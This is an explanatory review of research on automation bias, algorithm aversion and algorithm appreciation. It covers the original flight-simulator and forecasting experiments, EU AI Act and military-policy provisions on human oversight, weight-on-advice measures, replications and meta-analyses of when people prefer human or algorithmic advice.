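# Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation as a challenge to the automation bias thesis

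## What are automation bias, algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants, by following its wrong advice or by missing what it fails to flag. Algorithm aversion originally meant choosing a human forecaster over a more accurate algorithm after seeing the algorithm err. Later authors use the term for any reluctance to use algorithms. People show algorithm appreciation when they give the same advice more weight if they believe it comes from an algorithm than if they believe it comes from a person.

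The idea of automation bias comes from 1990s research on cockpit computers. The terms "algorithm aversion" and "algorithm appreciation" come from experiments on forecasting and advice, published in 2015 and 2019, whose results seem to conflict. All three concepts matter for human oversight, in which a person reviews an AI system's output and can reject it. The reviewer can fail by accepting bad output or by rejecting good output.

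### The over-trust thesis

The over-trust thesis is the claim that people tend to defer to machines, so that human oversight becomes a formality. The strongest version of the argument is that reviewers have less reason to keep checking a system as it improves, because they add safety only when it is wrong and they notice and act. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites a review that found more automation bias errors among people whose aid was constantly accurate than among people whose aid varied. The paper adds that current AI's errors often look plausible. On this argument, reviewers are least attentive when a rare, plausible error arrives, so their approval gives only an appearance of control. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a Georgetown University policy brief by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, similarly warns that automation bias erodes a user's ability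 to control an AI system meaningfully.

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka set out the idea behind automation bias in a 1996 book chapter. On their account, people treat automation as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", a definition that Goddard (2012) repeats in *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*. A heuristic is a mental shortcut, which here means looking at the computer instead of the evidence. This leads to errors of commission, in which the operator acts on the system's wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which the operator fails to act because the system raised no alert.

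Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known test in 1999. Eighty students used a simple flight simulator, where they tracked a moving target with a joystick and pressed buttons when their aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told these students that the aid could err but the gauges and map were always accurate. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and made recommendations that the instruments contradicted on six others.

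According to Skitka's final report to NASA on this research, *Automation*, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong recommendations (65%), and almost a quarter of them followed all six. Yet they underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. People can evidently over-rely on a machine while having a low opinion of it, so "over-trust" is a slightly misleading name for over-reliance.

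Experienced pilots did no better in a related test. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which the alerting system falsely reported an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators would show a real fire. Virtually all of them shut down an engine anyway, then said on a questionnaire that the message alone would not have been enough to diagnose a fire. Skitka and colleagues suggested that this happens because people avoid mental effort, slacken when they share a task (even with a computer), and treat the computer as an authority. By 2012 Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt had reviewed studies across several fields and concluded that automation bias is a "fairly robust and generic effect" (quoted in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*).

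### Two policy texts

Lawmakers have since written the concept into rules for AI. Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems, which include tools for hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply such a system in a form that lets overseers "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, a tendency the article calls automation bias. Overseers must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, or stop the system.

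These duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, and the National Law Review reported that it postponed the August 2026 date for stand-alone high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for those systems and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

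The second text is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023 and which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024. It has no legal force. Under paragraph G, states should train the people who use or approve military AI, so that they understand its capabilities and limitations and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, explain that automation bias occurs when humans over-trust a machine and agree with it thoughtlessly. Steene helped draft the Declaration.

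Neither text names the opposite error, which is rejecting a system's good advice. On a generous reading, the duty to understand what a system can do gives some protection against it, since people who know a system's strengths have less reason to reject its good advice. But Article 14 warns overseers only about automation bias, and the power it gives them is to reject a system's output. Kahn and colleagues, in their study of West Point cadets, suggest two reasons for this emphasis in military policy: plausible false outputs are the typical AI failure at present, and people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action. As an example of the opposite error, they cite the USS *Vincennes*, the American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification.

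It is also unclear how much awareness reduces automation bias itself. In a second experiment, Skitka put 144 students into one-person and two-person crews. Neither a second crew member nor an on-screen prompt to verify each recommendation reduced either kind of error. Explicitly teaching students about the two errors reduced the number of wrong recommendations they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not reduce errors of omission. Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that the word "over-reliance" can misdescribe what went wrong, and that training does not address all the causes. *Automation bias in the AI Act* similarly concludes that Article 14 focuses on providers and poorly covers design and context as causes.

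### Misuse, disuse and the four outcomes of advice

Human-factors researchers had named both errors before either policy text existed. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse (overreliance on automation) from disuse (neglecting or underusing it). They traced much disuse to false alarms, which become common when designers ignore how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose a fault is present in one check out of 1,000, and an alarm catches 99% of faults but also goes off in 1% of the checks where nothing is wrong. Only about one alarm in eleven will be real. Operators who learn this may start ignoring alarms, including real ones.

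Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, give one example of people relying on automation too much and one of people relying on it too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

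When a system gives advice that is either right or wrong, and a person either follows or rejects it, there are four possible outcomes:

| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | Correct override |

Errors of commission belong in the over-reliance cell. Errors of omission do too, if the absence of an alert counts as advice that nothing is wrong.

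Goddard describes misuse and disuse as opposite ends of a spectrum. This fairly describes how readily someone uses a system overall, but the same person can make both errors. For example, a reviewer who cannot tell good advice from bad might accept 80% of recommendations at random. If 90 out of 100 recommendations are right, this reviewer will on average reject 18 right ones and follow 8 wrong ones. A more suspicious reviewer would follow fewer wrong recommendations but reject more right ones. To reduce both errors, the reviewer would have to get better at telling good advice from bad.

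The same bookkeeping shows when a reviewer is worth having. Let *p* be the share of cases that the system gets right, *a* the share of right advice that the reviewer follows, and *r* the share of wrong advice that the reviewer rejects and replaces with the right answer. The accuracy of the two together is

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*r*.

The pair's accuracy exceeds the system's own accuracy, *p*, only if the reviewer corrects more errors than they introduce, which means (1 − *p*)*r* must be greater than *p*(1 − *a*). In these terms, the over-trust thesis is that *a* is close to 1 and *r* is close to 0, so the pair performs about as well as the machine alone.

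Skitka's figures fit this result, though for a different reason. The aid was right on 88 of the 100 events. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.67 on average, against 83.68 for students without it, so the aid improved their performance, but they did barely better than the aid alone. They did not simply follow it. They responded correctly to about 5.6 of the 12 events on which the aid failed, and responded incorrectly or not at all to about 5 of the 88 on which it was right. These errors cancelled most of the gain from correcting the aid's failures, though some were probably slips under a heavy workload and had nothing to do with distrust.

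The more accurate a system is, the smaller the share of its right recommendations a reviewer can overturn without doing more harm than good. If the system is right 99% of the time, a reviewer who corrects errors at the students' rate does net harm by overturning more than about one right recommendation in 210. This calculation treats all errors as equally serious, which they seldom are in practice. If a wrong recommendation could kill someone and a needless rejection wastes only a few minutes, a reviewer who rejects a lot of right advice may still be well worth having.

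### Measuring how far people follow advice

Many experiments ask for a number instead of a yes or no, and people can then follow advice part of the way. The usual measure is weight on advice (WOA), the share of the distance from a first estimate to the advice that a person moves after receiving it:

WOA = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Suppose someone guesses from a photograph that a person weighs 140 lb, receives the advice 163 lb, and settles on 150 lb. The guess has moved 10 lb out of a possible 23, so WOA = 10/23 = 0.43. A value of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means the person adopted it. If the advice equals the first estimate, WOA is undefined.

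WOA measures how far the guesser moved toward the advice, regardless of the true answer. Here it is 0.43 whether the person in the photograph weighs 165 lb or 145 lb. At 165 lb, the guesser should have moved much further. At 145 lb, the guesser moved too far, and adopting the advice entirely would have been even worse.

For this reason it matters what an experimenter compares. Some studies compare an algorithm's advice with the participant's own judgment. Participants who give the advice little weight may simply prefer their own opinion, and would then discount a human adviser just as much, so the result doesn't establish an aversion to algorithms. Kahn and colleagues' definition of algorithm aversion, rejecting algorithmic recommendations in favour of one's own judgment, is based on this comparison.

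Other studies compare an algorithm with another person, typically by attaching different labels to identical advice, which isolates the effect of the source. Findings of algorithm appreciation come from this comparison, but it can also show no difference or a preference for the person. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* describes three studies by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc in which participants were no more likely to follow a numerical prediction from an algorithm than one from a human expert. In the third study, with civil servants, they were less likely to follow the algorithm. Such results show which source people prefer, but not whether they should have followed either one.

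To answer that, a study must compare actual reliance with warranted reliance, meaning reliance as far as the system's accuracy, compared with the alternatives, justifies. Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of experiments in economics, makes the point that nobody can infer good calibration from use alone. For numerical estimates there is a simple benchmark. If the person's errors and the adviser's errors are independent and neither leans in one direction, the most accurate combination gives the advice a weight of

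*s*² / (*s*² + *t*²),

where *s* is the typical size (the standard deviation) of the person's errors and *t* that of the adviser's. Two equally good judges should meet halfway, at 0.5. If the person's errors are typically twice as large as the algorithm's, the right weight is 0.8.

If people in this last position gave the advice a weight of 0.43 when they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from a person, they would show algorithm appreciation but still rely on the algorithm far too little. If the algorithm were poor and its advice deserved a weight of 0.1, people who gave it the same weights would still show appreciation, but they would rely on it too much. To establish whether trust is too high or too low, we have to compare people's reliance with the reliance that the advice warrants.

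Skitka, Mosier and Burdick could identify a bias because their experiment had a standard for when relying on the aid was justified. The instruments were always right and the students knew it, so following the aid was never justified when it contradicted the instruments. People who supervise AI systems in practice rarely have an infallible instrument to check, so they have to use the system's record to judge how much to rely on it.

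## What did the original experiments find?

Simple statistical formulas had often outperformed human judges long before researchers tested whether people would use them. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies in which people and formulas forecast the same outcomes, such as academic performance and parole violations, and found that the formulas did better. In 2000 Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies of predictions about human health and behaviour. Formulas outperformed people by 10% on average, and far more studies favoured formulas than favoured people. *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, starts from these reviews. It uses "algorithm" for any evidence-based forecasting formula or rule, including one a person could work out on paper.

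Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) report in *Algorithm appreciation* that experts who heard about Meehl's findings were sceptical, and that similar anecdotes circulated for decades before anyone tested this distrust in experiments. The distrust looked like a plain mistake, since rejecting the more accurate forecaster reduces accuracy. But an average over many fields does not show that a particular formula beats a particular person, so Dietvorst and colleagues built a statistical model for each of their tasks and compared its performance with that of their own participants.

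### Betting on a model or on a person

The original experiments on algorithm aversion tested the hypothesis that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human after seeing both make the same mistake. For example, a driver who picks a slow route will probably keep trusting their own judgment, but may stop trusting a satnav that does the same.

In Study 1, 361 people in a university laboratory played the part of an admissions officer for an MBA, a master's degree in business. They read details of real past applicants, such as test scores and work experience, and forecast how each one had ranked among classmates, as a percentile. The measure of success combined grades, classmates' respect, the prestige of the first employer and later promotions and raises. The model used the same information. The researchers randomly assigned participants to four conditions:

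- **Control:** participants saw no forecasts.
- **Human:** they made 15 forecasts and learned the right answer after each.
- **Model:** they saw 15 of the model's forecasts, each with the right answer.
- **Model-and-human:** they made 15 forecasts and saw their own, the model's and the right answer each time.

All participants then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would set their bonus for all of the next ten forecasts. Each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth would earn them $1.

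The other studies changed parts of this design. Study 2 put everyone in the model-and-human condition and varied the payment rule. Studies 3a and 3b recruited people online and asked them to rank US states by their number of departing airline passengers, with ten practice forecasts and one paid forecast. In Study 4 the alternative to the model was another participant. The model had the smaller average error every time:

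| Study | Participants | Task | Model's error | Human error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 361 | MBA success | 22.1 percentiles | 26.6 percentiles |
| 2 | 206 | MBA success | 22.6 percentiles | 28.6 percentiles |
| 3a | 410 | Airline passengers | 4.5 ranks | 8.9 ranks |
| 3b | 1,036 | Airline passengers | 4.3 ranks | 8.3 ranks |
| 4 | 354 | MBA success | 22.0 percentiles | 26.6 percentiles |

Two later analyses of the raw data give exact counts of what people chose: *An example data analysis*, by the behavioural scientist Jason Collins, for Study 1, and *Reproducing the original findings* for Study 3b. These are the shares who bet on the model:

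| Condition | Study 1 | Study 3b |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 65% (59 of 91) | 54% (145 of 267) |
| Human | 63% (57 of 90) | 60% (157 of 261) |
| Model | 26% (23 of 90) | 44% (111 of 253) |
| Model-and-human | 23% (21 of 90) | 42% (106 of 255) |

Most people who had not seen the model's forecasts bet on it, compared with a minority of those who had. Practising the task themselves made no significant difference.

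The model-and-human condition is the most striking because people there could compare the two forecasters directly. Across the five studies, 610 of the 741 people in it (82%) saw the model make smaller errors than the human on average. Yet they were among the least likely to choose it. In Studies 1, 3b and 4, even when Dietvorst and colleagues left out the minority who had seen the human do better, the remaining people chose the model significantly less often than those who had never seen it perform. In Study 3a the difference was not significant (p = .111, meaning chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 11% of the time). Because of this and some weaker results in similar earlier studies, the researchers repeated Study 3a with a much larger sample as Study 3b, where the same comparison gave p = .002.

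The direction of the effect is better established than its size. Seeing the model perform reduced the share of participants who chose it by 40 percentage points in Study 1, but by only 14 in Study 3b, where the model's advantage was much larger. The larger advantage may have weakened the effect somewhat, but the two studies also differed in their participants, payments and amount of practice, so the comparison can't establish this.

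### How confidence changed

Participants also rated their confidence in each forecaster from 1 to 5. In Study 1, average confidence in the model was 3.04 in the control condition and 2.49 among people who had seen only the model perform. Participants' average confidence in their own forecasts was 2.70 in the control condition and 2.47 among those who had seen only their own results, a difference that could be due to chance. Seeing the model's results significantly lowered confidence in the model in all four studies that tested this, but seeing the human's results significantly lowered confidence in the human only in Study 4, where the human was someone other than the participant.

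Some of the lost confidence was justified. People in the control condition of Study 1 guessed that the model would come within 5 percentiles of the truth 47% of the time. Judging by the bonuses it would have earned, it did so about 18% of the time. People who had seen only the model's forecasts guessed 28%, which was still too high but much closer. They overestimated themselves by more, guessing 33% when participants managed about 14%.

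Even this does not fully explain the choices. In the model-and-human condition, participants guessed 37% for the model and 32% for themselves on average, yet more than three-quarters bet on themselves. Across the studies, most people who had equal confidence in the two forecasters chose the human.

The MBA model was not very accurate. If the applicants' true percentiles were spread evenly from 0 to 100, someone who answered 50 every time would be wrong by 25 on average. The model was wrong by 22 and the participants by 27, so anyone who watched the model for 15 rounds saw many large errors. The airline task is a better test of whether people abandon a good algorithm. Answering 25 every time in that task would miss by 12.5 ranks on average, while the model missed by about 4. People still abandoned the model, but fewer did so than in the MBA task.

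Participants in every condition thought the model was more likely than a human to be exactly right. This did not support one explanation Dietvorst and colleagues considered, that people choose humans because they want a perfect forecast and think only a human could produce one. Participants also greatly overestimated both the model and themselves. The control group in Study 3b expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states perfectly and expected to rank 17 perfectly themselves, but the model managed 6 and they managed 2.

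### The same advice under two labels

Most people in the control conditions bet on the model, so the 2015 results do not show a general distrust of algorithms. Logg and colleagues pointed out that other researchers had cited the paper as evidence of such distrust. Their own experiments tested how people treat an algorithm's advice before they receive any performance feedback.

The researchers gave all participants the same advice but told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Both labels were true, because the advice was the average of many earlier participants' estimates, and averaging is a simple algorithm. The researchers then measured weight on advice, where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it.

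In the first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph. He weighed 164 lb, and the advice they received was 163 lb. People gave the advice a weight of 0.45 when they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from other participants. The researchers then chose tasks for which an algorithm might seem out of place. When 215 people forecast where songs would land on the Billboard chart, the weights were 0.37 for algorithmic advice and 0.21 for human advice. When 286 people predicted how attractive, funny and enjoyable someone would find a potential date, the weights were 0.38 and 0.26.

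Specialists did not expect this. The team showed the matchmaking materials to 119 researchers, recruited mainly through the mailing list of the Society for Judgment and Decision Making, and offered a prize for accurate predictions. On average, these researchers predicted that people would give the human advice 0.14 more weight than the algorithm's. People actually gave the algorithm's advice more weight, by almost as much.

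Another experiment let some participants pick their adviser, because the label could matter less when people compare the two sources side by side. Of these 52 people, 39 (75%) chose the algorithm over another participant.

Logg and colleagues then took the airline task from the 2015 paper and asked 403 people, who received no performance feedback, whose forecast should set their bonus. When the alternative was another participant's forecast, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own. This gap suggests that some apparent aversion to algorithms is really attachment to one's own opinion. Dietvorst and colleagues had noticed a similar pattern in their own data, where people were more willing to bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves.

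The human advice in these experiments came from ordinary participants or groups of them, except in some tasks of the experiment with professionals, where it came from entrants in a forecasting tournament. This limits how far the results extend to human experts, because Hou and Jung (2021), in *Who is the Expert?*, produced both appreciation and aversion just by changing how they described the human and the algorithm.

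### Professionals who discounted all advice

The last numbered experiment compared 301 online participants with 70 people who worked in US national security, many of whom made forecasts in their jobs. Both groups guessed the weight of the man in the photograph and estimated the probability of three events: Tesla delivering more than 80,000 battery-powered cars in 2016, a Western government imposing sanctions over a cyber attack by the end of that year, and Britain formally starting to leave the EU before July 2017.

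The online participants again gave more weight to advice when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm. The professionals gave little weight to advice from either source. As a result, their forecasts were less accurate than the online participants' when the advice had the algorithm label. The two groups were about equally accurate when it had the human label.

The loss of accuracy is the weaker part of this result, because it rests on three events and some of the advice was poor. Logg and colleagues scored forecasts with the Brier score, a measure of squared error on which 0 is perfect, 2 is the worst possible and always answering 50% scores 0.5. The advice scored 0.08 on Tesla and 0.42 on Britain, but 1.55 on the sanctions. The advised probability of sanctions was only 12%, and they came two days before the deadline. Someone who adopted all three pieces of advice would have averaged 0.68,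 worse than always answering 50%. The professionals did worse than people who gave the advice more weight, but on a different set of events their scepticism might have helped them.

Not all professionals discount algorithms this heavily. Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, gave general practitioners realistic descriptions of hypothetical patients and advice from an existing cancer risk calculator. On average, the doctors gave the calculator as much weight as their own judgement, which was more weight than online participants gave the algorithm in any of the three labelling experiments above.

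### Appreciation and under-reliance together

In another experiment, with 671 people, Logg and colleagues compared how much participants relied on advice with how much they should have. Some participants in an estimation task learned that their advice came from one person, chosen at random from 314 earlier participants. Others learned that it came from an algorithm based on the estimates of all 314.

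These two kinds of advice deserve very different weights. For one other participant, who is on average an equally good judge, the ideal weight is 0.5. Averaging 314 estimates cancels most of the individual errors. If those errors are independent and lean in no direction, the variance of the average is 1/314 of one person's, and the ideal weight is

*s*² / (*s*² + *s*²/314) = 314/315 ≈ 1.

If everyone tends to guess too low, averaging will not remove that shared error. Keeping part of your own guess doesn't help either, because it contains the same error. The best policy is to use the algorithm's estimate instead of your own.

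| Source of advice | Actual weight | Ideal weight | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 0.24 | 0.5 | 0.26 |
| Algorithm using 314 people | 0.34 | 1.0 | 0.66 |

The participants showed algorithm appreciation, since 0.34 is more than 0.24. They also under-relied on the algorithm by much more than they under-relied on the person. (The paper prints 0.66 and 0.26 where a reader might expect the weights themselves, but these figures are the shortfalls.)

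A rough calculation shows how much accuracy people lost by giving advice too little weight. If a person's own typical error is 1, and errors are again assumed to be independent, giving one other person's advice a weight of 0.24 reduces the typical error to 0.80, and the ideal weight would reduce it to 0.71. Giving the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.34 reduces the error to 0.66, and adopting it fully would reduce the error to about 0.06. So people gained more from the algorithm's advice than from the other person's, but they also missed a much larger possible improvement.

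Some of this was arguably reasonable. Participants were told that the algorithm was "based on" 314 estimates, but not how good it was. Those who did not know how much averaging can improve accuracy had reason for some caution.

### How well the results hold up

Other researchers can check a result by rerunning the analysis on the original data (a reproduction) or by repeating the experiment with new people (a replication). Where people have tried to reproduce the 2015 paper's results, they have succeeded. The numbers in *An example data analysis* and *Reproducing the original findings* match the published ones for Studies 1 and 3b. *Reproducing the original findings* also reports that statcheck, a program that looks for inconsistencies among reported statistics, found no problems in the paper.

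*Replication report resources*, a guide for people planning to repeat the 2015 work, describes Jung and Seiter's 2021 replication of Study 3b as the only published one and reports that its effect was similar in size to the original.

A smaller experiment with a different design did not find the effect. In *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, Leffrang, Bösch and Müller (2023) asked 87 people to forecast river levels over ten rounds, with advice labelled as coming from either an algorithm or an expert. The first round's advice was badly wrong, and participants who followed it lost 30% of their starting tokens. Reliance on the algorithm did not then fall more than reliance on the expert, and it grew more over the later rounds, when the advice was good. With only 42 and 45 people in the two groups, the study could easily have missed a modest drop. The design may also matter, because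 participants could adjust their reliance every round, while those in the 2015 studies chose once. A single bad forecast may have a less lasting effect when good ones follow it.

In other tasks too, people have preferred advice labeled as coming from an algorithm. In *Human preferences toward algorithmic advice in a word association task*, participants changed their answers 31% of the time after advice from an algorithm and 18% of the time after advice from people, across 2,772 responses.

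In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person, and some with no one. People preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind of conversation changed how much they chose to donate. A donation has no right answer, so this result provides little evidence about over-reliance or under-reliance, but it is a reason not to treat a stated preference for AI advice as a measure of its influence.

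Much of the wider literature is harder to check. In *Why I don't trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*, Collins (2025) reports reading hundreds of experimental papers on how people work with algorithms. Collins found weak theory, small samples and hardly any preregistration (publishing a study's plan before collecting data). Fewer than 10% of the papers had openly available data. When Collins asked authors for data and materials, about 20% sent what was needed within a day, and most never answered. Collins also doubts that replications will expose the weak results, because many of these experiments use custom software or models that outsiders cannot easily rebuild.

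Collins bases the criticism on personal experience as a reader, not a systematic survey, and aims it mainly at computer science and human-computer interaction, while allowing for exceptions. The two original papers do better by these standards. Both teams made their data public, and Logg and colleagues preregistered every numbered experiment except the first.

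## Why do the findings differ, and can they be reconciled?

The 2015 and 2019 papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg and colleagues regard their results as consistent with those of Dietvorst and colleagues because, in their view, people are willing to use algorithms before they receive performance feedback, and some become unwilling after seeing the algorithms make errors.

### Performance feedback and self-confidence

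Feedback explains the difference between those two papers better than it explains the wider literature. People sometimes prefer a human even when they haven't seen an algorithm fail. In Promberger and Baron (2006), people who were asked to imagine being patients followed a recommendation to have an operation more often if it came from a doctor than if it came from a computer.

Errors do not always put people off algorithms. In a 1999 study by Dijkstra, people continued to prefer a computer's output after seeing it err. Irlenbusch reports that Filiz and colleagues (2021) found that experience and feedback reduced aversion in forecasting tasks, as people learned how accurate the algorithm was compared with the alternative. The effect of feedback may depend on how good people expected the algorithm to be.

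Overconfidence can also look like distrust of algorithms. Logg and colleagues suggest that this is why fewer of their participants chose the algorithm when they could bet on themselves. Participants' average confidence was 2.86 in their own estimate and 2.53 in another participant's, a sign of overconfidence, since they cannot all be better than one another. But those who could bet on themselves had an average confidence of 3.72 in the algorithm's estimate, so most of them did not think they were better than the algorithm.

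Other experiments support a role for self-confidence. Irlenbusch reports that Jung and Seiter (2021) put forecasters under time pressure, which made them less confident in their own forecasts and more willing to rely on an algorithm. A wish to stay in control may also matter. In work by Ivanova-Stenzel (2025), people underused both human and AI agents that demonstrably outperformed them, so they seemed reluctant to hand over a decision to anyone.

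In the 2015 study where the alternative to the model was a stranger's forecast, seeing the model perform also made people less willing to use it. Neither overconfidence nor a wish for control explains this.

The findings differ partly because researchers use the same words for different comparisons. Jussupow, Benbasat and Heinzl (2024), in *An integrative perspective on algorithm aversion and appreciation in decision-making*, define aversion as a preference for humans over algorithms. They distinguish four kinds of decision, depending on whether people are evaluating algorithms, human advisers, their own judgement or some combination of these. This classification helps researchers see which results are comparable, but it does not predict which source people will prefer.

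### Does the task decide?

People may also prefer algorithms for some tasks and humans for others. Under the capability–personalization framework that Qin and colleagues (2025) propose in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, people prefer AI only if they believe that it is more capable than humans at the task and that the task does not need tailoring to an individual. Otherwise, they prefer a human.

MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* reports that people tend to prefer AI for predicting a product's sales or identifying the period of a painting, where AI has proved capable and the task needs little personalization. They are reluctant to use it for diagnosing skin cancer or recommending films, where it can match people but the task seems personal. They also prefer a human to run an experiment with human participants, which needs little personalization but which AI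 has not been shown to do well.

The team tested the framework with a meta-analysis that statistically combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. According to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), the studies involved 93 decision contexts, such as cancer diagnosis. Coders rated each context for how capable AI seemed and how much personalization the task seemed to need.

The team measured preferences with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the responses. A positive *d* means that people favoured AI. The average was 0.27 where both conditions held and −0.50 elsewhere. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* gives separate figures for the four combinations, after the removal of eight outliers:

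| AI seems more capable? | Personalization seems necessary? | Average *d* | 80% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.27 | −0.14 to 0.67 |
| Yes | Yes | −0.43 | −0.67 to −0.19 |
| No | Yes | −0.36 | −0.87 to 0.15 |
| No | No | −0.47 | −1.12 to 0.17 |

The averages fit the framework well, but individual studies vary a lot. The last column shows the range in which about 80% of new studies of each kind should fall. If the effects follow a bell curve, roughly one new study in five would find aversion even when both conditions hold.

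People unsurprisingly prefer AI for tasks at which it seems better. The more informative claim is that this preference can reverse, from 0.27 to −0.43, when the task also seems to require personalization. That claim rests on a fairly small part of the data, only 27 results from 14 samples.

The framework did better than some alternatives. Thirteen coders also rated how analytical and how emotional each context was. When the team sorted tasks by these two ratings, or by one of them combined with capability or personalization, no group of tasks showed a statistically significant preference for AI. This counts against the simpler idea that people accept algorithms for logical tasks and reject them for emotional ones.

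The framework does not explain the two papers that started the debate as well. Logg and colleagues found appreciation when people predicted romantic attraction, which seems very personal. In the 2015 studies, feedback changed people's choices even though the task stayed the same. A drop in the model's perceived capability does not seem to explain this, because people who saw both forecasters rated the model as slightly more accurate and still mostly bet on themselves.

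A person's position also affects how personal a task seems. MIT Sloan notes that a recruiter may regard screening CVs as impersonal, while the applicants regard it as very personal. Many of the pooled studies asked how customers, patients or job applicants react. People who supervise an AI system are usually closer to the recruiter's position, so the pooled averages may exaggerate supervisors' reluctance.

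### What the other meta-analyses add

Two other meta-analyses, *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) and *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025), each highlight a single overall average, which Qin's team does not do. Both averages show mild aversion.

| Meta-analysis | Results | Participants | Average *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | 442 from 163 studies | 82,078 | 0.27 if both conditions hold, −0.50 otherwise |
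| Zehnle and colleagues | 440 from 172 studies | 76,142 | −0.21 |
| Li and colleagues | 287 from 136 studies | 119,358 | −0.15 |

An effect of −0.21 is small. If responses follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen response to AI would be more favourable than a randomly chosen response to a human about 44% of the time. The variation between studies matters more than this average. *Descriptive Statistics*, the results file for Zehnle's meta-analysis, gives a 95% prediction interval from −1.20 to 0.78, so a new study could find strong aversion or strong appreciation. The three meta-analyses also draw on much the same literature, so they do not independently confirm one another.

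Some of the variation depends on whether the algorithm is compared with an expert or a non-expert. In *Descriptive Statistics*, people preferred human experts to AI (*d* = −0.27) but showed no preference between AI and non-experts (*d* = 0.01). About four-fifths of the results compared AI with experts. Logg and colleagues mostly compared algorithms with ordinary participants, which helps explain why they did not find aversion but does not fully explain why they found appreciation, since the average effect for non-experts is almost zero.

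People are also more comfortable with AI that advises than with AI that acts. Li and colleagues found that, with other factors held constant, acceptance was 0.34 standard deviations lower when AI carried out a task with little or no human intervention than when it gave advice that people could ignore. Zehnle's team found an average of −0.28 for AI with extensive autonomy and −0.05 (not significantly different from zero) for AI with limited autonomy. Human oversight usually leaves the final decision with a person, which is the situation in which people resist AI least.

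Aversion has weakened over time. In Zehnle's data, the average was −0.42 for studies published from 2015 to 2019 and −0.12 for those published from 2020. Li and colleagues also found a rise in acceptance. Part of the change could come from researchers choosing different tasks and systems. Zehnle's data end with work published in 2023, so they are little help in understanding how people respond to today's chatbots.

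Study design also makes some difference. Qin's and Zehnle's teams both found more negative responses to AI when each participant evaluated both AI and a human than when each evaluated only one. Zehnle and colleagues also conclude that effects shrink in more realistic studies, but their evidence is weaker. Aversion was slightly smaller in studies that rewarded good decisions or measured actual behaviour, but neither difference was statistically significant, and the average effect in field studies was −0.25.

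The meta-analyses disagree about robots. Qin's team found more appreciation for physical robots than for algorithms without a body, while Zehnle's found that aversion was by far the strongest toward robots (*d* = −0.83), though that figure comes from only 13 results. Qin's team also found more appreciation in countries with low unemployment and more aversion in countries with high levels of education and internet use. These differences between countries could have many causes, and the conflict over robots shows how much such patterns can depend on which studies a team includes.

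### Is it doubt about ability, or dislike?

Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022), in *How to overcome algorithm aversion*, propose that people lose confidence faster in an algorithm than in a human because they think algorithms, unlike humans, cannot learn from their mistakes. If so, people would expect an algorithm that errs to keep erring, but think a person who errs may improve. Seven preregistered studies supported this account.

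In *Building Trust with the Algorithms in Our Lives*, Walsh describes an experiment in which 75% of participants thought a psychologist would be better than an algorithm at evaluating someone's personality. Other participants were shown that both had improved from 60% to 80% accuracy over a year, and 66% of them chose the algorithm. These records showed both that the algorithm could learn and that it was as accurate as the psychologist, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of learning. *Preventing algorithm aversion* tests this more cleanly by using a label. In its five studies, with 1,167 participants and real payments, people used algorithms more when they were labeled "learning".

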